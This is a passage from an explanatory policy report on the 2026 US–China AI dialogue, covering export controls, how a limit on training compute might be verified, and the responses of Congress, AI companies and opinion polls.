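The talks could also give away an advantage if Washington relaxed its controls to keep them going. Before the May summit, House Select Committee Democrats complained in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting in Beijing* (2026) that the administration had not consulted Congress or said what Trump was willing to give up. Roll Call reports that the H200 chips that Washington licensed for China in May brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, so the concession,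 if it was one, had changed little by then.

In November the administration instead restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad. If Beijing had hoped to win relief from controls by agreeing to an AI dialogue, it had not succeeded by early December. The sceptics' fear could still come true in a larger trade bargain, because the same officials handle both trade and AI.

### Could inspectors check a limit on AI?

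Harding, Amodei, the letter's supporters and 17 senators all want verification. Whether it is possible depends on the promise. A promise to attend a meeting can be checked without inspectors. A promise not to train a model above a certain size is much harder to check, but it may still be possible because large training runs need a great deal of equipment.

Suppose the two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it can do about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days. To exceed the limit in that time, a company would need about 32,000 chips and perhaps 45 megawatts of electricity, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Inspectors could look for the buildings and power lines without reading any code.

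The governments would also have to know how many chips exist and where they are, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes tracking chips as well as checking how their owners use them. Smuggling makes the count unreliable. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, 4,000 chips would be enough after three years, and a company could hide those much more easily.

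*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, examines several ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. One is mutual verification, in which each side would inspect the hardware and software that the other relies on. Another is confidential computing, in which a machine can prove what program it ran without revealing the private data. The report also argues that strict control over even one part of the AI supply chain can be useful. An agreement on the very largest data centres, for example, could work if small ones could not produce the most dangerous models, even though inspectors would miss other things, as critics of verification often point out.

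A bill before Congress, by the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would require advanced American chips to include a way to track their location, and exporters to report any chips that were diverted or tampered with. The bill is meant to catch smugglers, but the same information could also support an agreement with China. Beijing would object, since it already suspects that American chips might contain back doors. American companies also dislike the bill because, their lobbyists wrote, even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" over the technology would do harm. Beijing and the companies might accept a tracking device more readily if Chinese and American engineers had examined its design together.

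*AI Verification is needed for the US & China* compares work on AI verification to the early years of nuclear verification and calls for many more teams to build and test systems. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured underground nuclear explosions. In 1974 the two governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such tests, but it did not take effect until 1990. The scientists were able to start while their governments were still competing fiercely, without either side having to trust the other first.

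No tested system yet exists for checking whether a country is complying with a limit on AI training. That is a fair reason for scepticism, but talks could still be useful because the two countries would have to talk to build such a system.

### Does talking take the place of restraint?

A politician who doesn't want to restrict AI companies can point to talks as proof that he is acting. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the two governments holding talks in September while Trump rejected guardrails in public. Harding, who has a similar worry about China, wants Washington to define stability as the absence of coercive Chinese behaviour, not merely as continued meetings between leaders.

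However, the talks probably displaced very little restraint, because Trump opposed shared limits on frontier models both before and after the September agreement, and Beijing had not offered any. The risk of talks replacing limits would be greater under a president who was close to imposing them and chose talks as an easier option.

There is also little evidence that the talks make either country safer. Neither government has announced that it restricted a model because of something it learned in them. Anthropic delayed its training run without needing an agreement with Beijing. Its aim was to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend.

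IFP's proposal offers a reasonable way to tell the two possibilities apart. If the next few meetings produce joint guidelines or a trial of a verification method, the two countries are using the talks to prepare for restraint. If officials are still exchanging general views a year from now while both countries' models have become much more powerful, the critics will have the better case.

The talks could also affect the American debate over regulating AI. Opponents of regulation often say that China will race ahead if the United States slows down, and a country that restrains itself alone does risk the worst outcome in the earlier payoff example. Even a modest Chinese commitment would weaken that objection, but if the commitment later proved false, it would strengthen the objection for years.

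### Did 2026 become less hostile?

If dialogue on AI made the countries safer, one might expect fewer hostile acts after the presidents agreed to it in May, and especially after officials first discussed AI in New York in September. The table lists some of what happened. The entries for May to August come from Harding, who was looking mainly for evidence of bad Chinese behaviour.

| Period in 2026 | Hostile or restrictive acts | Conciliatory acts |
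|---|---|---|
| After the May summit, to August | China detains Min Zin, an American researcher attending a conference at the Chinese government's invitation; the US targets firms in China and Hong Kong over their support for Iran | China releases Ezra Jin, an imprisoned pastor; the US lifts some of its Hong Kong sanctions |
| September | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of copying American models | The presidents agree on the AI dialogue and incident channel |
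| November | The US restricts Chinese companies' access to rented chips | Xi hosts Trump in Shenzhen |

Hostile acts continued, but in Harding's view they no longer stopped the leaders from meeting. He wrote in September that the relationship had a steadier "floor", although he thought its "ceiling" was low.

Harding described this floor eleven days before the New York meeting, which is a reason not to credit the AI talks with it. Trump and Xi had reached their trade truce in October 2025, when there was no official dialogue on AI. Both had strong economic reasons to keep the truce. The calmer relationship made it easier to add AI to the agenda, so it may have led to the talks rather than resulted from them.

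The date of an accusation is also a poor guide to when the hostile act took place, and a month may seem peaceful only because nobody discovered anything during it. In July 2026 Trump released intelligence that China had obtained the personal data of 220 million American voters, which China denied. If the charge is true, the theft happened earlier, perhaps years earlier. The American charges about distillation likewise go back to 2024.

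Chance also makes short periods hard to compare. If hostile acts occurred at random, at an average of two a month, a four-month period would have eight on average, but about one such period in five would have fewer than five or more than eleven. A fall from eight to five after a summit could easily be due to chance. Real acts also differ so much in seriousness that counting them is not very informative.

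There is no public record of officials using the incident channel to stop a misunderstanding. A single such case would be much better evidence than any count.

### How Congress, companies and the public responded

On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met, 17 senators sent Trump a letter supporting the dialogue. They asked for a formal agreement on how to develop and test AI, on human control of autonomous systems, and on "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that all 17 were Democrats and that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced AI. The agreement that the two governments announced later that week included none of what the senators had requested.

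The same day, Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand tighter controls on chips. Chuck Schumer, their leader, said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". Andy Kim, who had told Semafor in May that he was open to a dialogue, stood beside him. Kim appears to support both talks and export controls, so the two are not opposing positions in Congress.

Republicans also backed controls. A House committee had approved a version of Cotton's bill 42–0 in March, and Senate Republicans agreed to attach the chip bills to the annual defence bill, which then stalled until after the elections. According to Roll Call, most major AI companies and their suppliers lobbied against the bills, but Anthropic did not. China's government had said earlier in the year that such measures would disrupt the global semiconductor industry. Congress can tighten the controls regardless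 of what Bessent promises He Lifeng about a stable relationship.

The AI companies appear to have said little in public about the September agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay about a week before the summit, but the essay and the agreement were about different things.

Outside government, opinion on the September outcome was fairly warm. Analysts in The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) thought the AI dialogue might matter more in the long run than the extended tariff truce. The Shenzhen meeting caused more confusion. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", though neither government had described it in those words. It also reported Trump saying that he and Xi were both very interested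 in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition. The analysts who spoke to CNA the next day were more concerned with chip restrictions and unfinished tariff cuts.

No published poll seems to have asked Americans about the dialogue or the incident channel, but several have asked about the safety and pace of AI development. A large majority wants more caution. In Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released a few days after Xi left Washington, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. 47% wanted companies to slow down, and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

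People become less certain when a question mentions falling behind. In September, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarised a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries. In April, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. The wording may explain some of the difference, because "stricter rules" sounds less drastic than slowing down.

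Negotiating with Beijing is more popular than its opponents in Washington might expect. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), published just before the summit, reports a Chicago Council on Global Affairs finding that more than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, favoured cooperation and engagement with China. In a 2026 survey of Republican voters by ARI, an advocacy group that supports AI regulation, 77% liked the idea of Trump negotiating AI rules directly with China. Trump's name probably raised that figure, and Republicans might be less supportive of the same rules if a Democratic president negotiated them.

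A Brookings survey published on 5 December found a clearer difference between the parties. Democrats favoured cooperation with China, while Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage, according to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*. Many Republican voters may see no conflict between keeping that advantage and having Trump negotiate, which is roughly Bessent's position too.
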